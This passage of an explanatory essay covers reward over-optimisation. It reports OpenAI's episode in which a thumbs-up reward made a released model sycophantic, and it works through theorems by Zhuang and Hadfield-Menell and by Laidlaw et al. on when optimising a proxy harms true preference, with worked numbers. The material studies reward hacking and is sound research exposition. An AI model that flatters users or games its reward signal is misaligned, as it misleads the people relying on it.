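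The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signals together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for each unit of flattery and the thumbs data adds 3 points times its weight. At a weight of 0.2, each unit of flattery changes the total by −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so training removes it. If the weight rises to 0.4 while the users and both signals stay the same, the change is −1 + 1.2 = +0.2, so training adds as much flattery as it can.

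Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the users had responded well. Their response was a poor check on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because both record how people feel about an answer soon after reading it.

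The episode is good evidence that people can give high ratings to something they reject on reflection. It is weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because OpenAI published no measurements comparing score with quality. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

### When theory predicts harm, and when it promises safety

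*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes and always wants more of each. The system optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. Under these assumptions, a system that keeps optimising the proxy eventually reduces the omitted attributes as far as it can. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's true utility then falls without limit.

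The earlier example of a designer with ten units of effort shows what such a condition involves. With U = √s + √c, where s is style and c is comfort, the worst result was 3.16, which is bad but bounded. If instead U = ln s + ln c and S = ln s, no amount of style can make up for a complete lack of comfort.

| Effort on style | Effort on comfort | Score S | True preference U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
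| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

The last step adds only 0.1 to the score and takes 6.8 from true preference.

Latent search meets these assumptions only in part. Searching over pictures often involves no trade-off, so raising the score doesn't require losing what it omits. When there is a trade-off, as when DNO made a picture prettier but lost the fly, the generator limits how bad the result can be, and most searches end long before the score stops rising. The theorem also doesn't cover the heel that grows too high, because the scorer includes heel height but gives it the wrong value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies include letting the person revise the goal during optimisation, much as the shop does when it retrains its scorer.

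Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the outputs of a reference system, which for the shop is the generator before any search. They use the chi-squared divergence, χ², to measure how far optimisation has moved the outputs from that reference. χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference system's outputs, where w is how many times as likely an output is after optimisation as before.

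For single images, the argument takes three steps. First rescale S and U so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over ordinary output. The score then splits into

S = rU + √(1 − r²)·e,

where e is the part of the score unrelated to U, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After optimisation, the average of e can't exceed √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives

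average U ≥ [average S − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

True preference must therefore improve whenever the score has risen by more than √((1 − r²)χ²). Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses the same geometry, but r is more practical because it depends only on ordinary images, whereas their angle depends on all possible ones. The shop could estimate r by asking customers about a random sample of ordinary images.

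The guarantee can be calculated for best-of-n, whose divergence is exactly χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If scores are normally distributed, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the correlation exceeds the value in the last column.

| Images drawn, n | Average rise in S | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.29 | 0.70 |
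| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

In the earlier example, where the score was true preference plus an equal amount of noise, r is about 0.71. At that correlation, the theorem guarantees that choosing the highest-scoring of 12 images would leave the shop's customers better off on average. For the highest-scoring of 64, it guarantees only that they would be no more than 2.3 standard deviations worse off on average, although in that example they were 1.66 better off. The bound is lower than this result because it covers the worst error consistent with the correlation, and ordinary errors do less harm.

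Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, and report that this reduced reward hacking in four realistic settings, including training a language model. The difference matters most when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier case where 1% of a generator's images came to score above 10,000, the KL divergence was about 0.2, but the χ² divergence would be about 100 million.

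For a gradient search that returns one code, χ² is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. That doesn't mean the search will fail, and people did prefer ReNO's images after 50 updates. The two theorems are compatible because one describes where unlimited optimisation ends and the other describes how far optimisation can safely move from ordinary output. Most searches over a diffusion model's noise stop somewhere between those two points, where neither theorem predicts the result, so the only way to find out whether people prefer it is to ask them.
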